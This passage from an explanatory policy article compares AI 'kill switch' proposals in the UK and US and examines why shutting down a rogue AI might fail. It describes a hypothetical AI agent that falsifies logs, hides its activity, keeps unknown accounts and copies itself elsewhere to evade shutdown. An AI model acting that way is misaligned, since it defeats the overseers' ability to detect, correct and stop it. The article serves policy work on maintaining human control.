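Members of both houses of the UK Parliament have proposed a similar power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI worked on the House of Commons version with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. That version, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have let ministers create a power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency.

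Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. According to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), this version would apply to data centres and to AI systems available to many people or to essential services. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure with catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to infrastructure. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

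The Lords version goes further than the American bill in preparing for a shutdown. Regulations would have to require secure communication channels, regular emergency exercises and a review before the system restarted. Breaking these rules could lead to two years in prison. The exercises would test whether a company could receive a shutdown order and carry it out safely, but not whether a waterworks could keep running without the AI afterwards.

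The UK government rejected a call for an AI kill switch in September 2026. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The reasoning, reported by the BBC and relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere.

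This objection is strong when a foreign attacker is using the model, because the attacker can run it abroad. It is weaker when a British water company's own AI is misdirecting the pumps, since disconnecting that system would stop the harm even if the same model kept running elsewhere. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports the related criticism that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

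On 19 October the government proposed an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Better records wouldn't give ministers a shutdown power, but would help them decide whether they need one.

### Returning a plant to human control, or stopping a model

| Proposal | Who must prepare | What they must be able to stop | Running without the AI | Outcome |
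|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's draft | The plant's deployer | The AI's control of the plant | A fallback, with testing | Dropped before the bill passed |
| Montana's act | The plant's deployer | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Law since 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest AI companies | The model, or one customer's access to it | DHS considers backups when writing rules | In committee in late November 2026 |
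| UK amendment, Lords version | AI providers and data-centre operators | Data centres or widely used AI systems | Exercises in carrying out the order safely | Rejected by the government |

Suppose an AI system in a waterworks starts choosing bad pump settings. Under Montana's draft, the operator would have to be able to disconnect it and run the pumps by hand, while the same model could keep answering questions at a hospital in another state. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer might stop the model itself, and the pumps would stay at their last settings unless the waterworks had installed a backup control system.

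If a model running elsewhere attacks the waterworks, the utility can't stop it by switching off its own AI, so Montana's draft would be little help. The model's developer might be able to stop the attack by closing the attacker's account. A country that wants protection against both problems therefore needs working fallbacks in its plants and a way to stop models.

The US AI Kill Switch Act's power to suspend a single account deserves more attention than its power to order a full shutdown. If one utility's agent goes wrong, suspending that utility's account leaves every other customer's service running. A full shutdown makes sense when the fault is in the model itself, for example if attackers have found hidden instructions that work against every copy.

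### Why cutting the power might fail

A developer can't stop a copy of its model on a computer it doesn't control. Many people think the remaining option is to cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly. The paper treats cutting the power as the last of six steps, each of which can fail.

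| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control |
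| Force others to cut its network connections | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI moves abroad |

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that officials can't find the agent. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the agent could be at any of many small, inconspicuous sites.

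Data centres also have on-site generators to keep them running when they lose their grid connection, and in two recent events data centres did keep running after losing it. An order to the electricity company would therefore have to come with an order to the data centre's operator to switch off its generators. An operator that obeyed that order could have switched off the computers instead.

The remaining problems include unclear legal authority and uncertainty about how the institutions involved would carry out a shutdown order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting a data centre because its computers are causing harm thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

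The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system at a known location, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. In its example, a mid-sized firm adapts a leading model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and falsifies the logs the firm relies on. The model's original developer controls neither the adapted version nor the computers running it.

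The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not solve this case. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the agent, so it would have no duty to maintain an off switch. The developer might have such a duty for its own service, but shutting down that service wouldn't stop a separate copy. DHS could not order the electricity company or the owner of the rented computers to act unless they met the bill's conditions themselves. The Lords amendment would do better here, because it lets ministers give orders to data centres directly.

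Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism is only partly fair to the American bill, which requires developers to build the means of stopping their own systems. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect law would fail against an agent that can move to new computers faster than people can find it.

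Cutting power on a large scale could also damage the grid. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes the loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. When that much demand suddenly disappears, power stations are producing too much electricity and grid operators have to restore the balance. An order affecting several large data centres would be safer for the grid if it reduced their demand in stages, but this would give the AI more time.

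### When switching off causes the outage

Once a service depends on an AI system, switching the system off can cause the interruption that officials want to prevent. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid and keeping transport safe. If an AI system schedules a region's power stations and no one else can do the job, stopping it may cause a blackout even if its schedules were safe.

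An official who has to decide whether to shut down a suspect system could compare two costs. If a shutdown would prevent all the damage, it is worthwhile when:

chance that the system is dangerous × damage if it keeps running > cost of the shutdown

Suppose a dangerous system would do $500 million of damage if left running. If the plants that use it have a tested fallback, a shutdown costs $1 million and is worthwhile when the chance that the system is dangerous is above 0.2%. Without a fallback, the shutdown causes a blackout that costs $100 million, so the chance has to be above 20% for a shutdown to be worthwhile.

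If officials think there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, they should switch it off in the first case and leave it on in the second. In the second case they have to wait for more evidence, and meanwhile the system may do damage or hide the evidence, like the agent with the false logs in the Brown paper. A fallback therefore makes a false alarm less harmful and lets officials act on weaker suspicions.

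Shutting down an AI system is likely to become more disruptive the longer an operator depends on it, because staff lose their manual skills and the fallback goes out of date. After five years, the switch may still work, but staff may be too afraid to use it.

Companies are also trying to make shutdowns faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers and can't be shut down by unplugging one machine, so companies are combining ways to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and remove the resources they use. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI system monitoring its agents.

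An automatic monitor can react within seconds, but it can also raise false alarms. Suppose it checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one of them as dangerous. Stopping only that session makes one customer start again, while stopping the model for everyone causes an outage every day. An automatic shutdown should therefore affect as little as possible, and people should decide whether to extend it, unless waiting for them would be more dangerous than the outage.

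Stopping an AI session that runs a power station takes more care than stopping one that writes code. The developer's monitor can detect that the agent is behaving strangely, but probably can't determine whether the plant is ready to run without it. Stopping the session is much less risky if the plant has a fallback that takes over when the AI's commands stop, as the cooling plants did.
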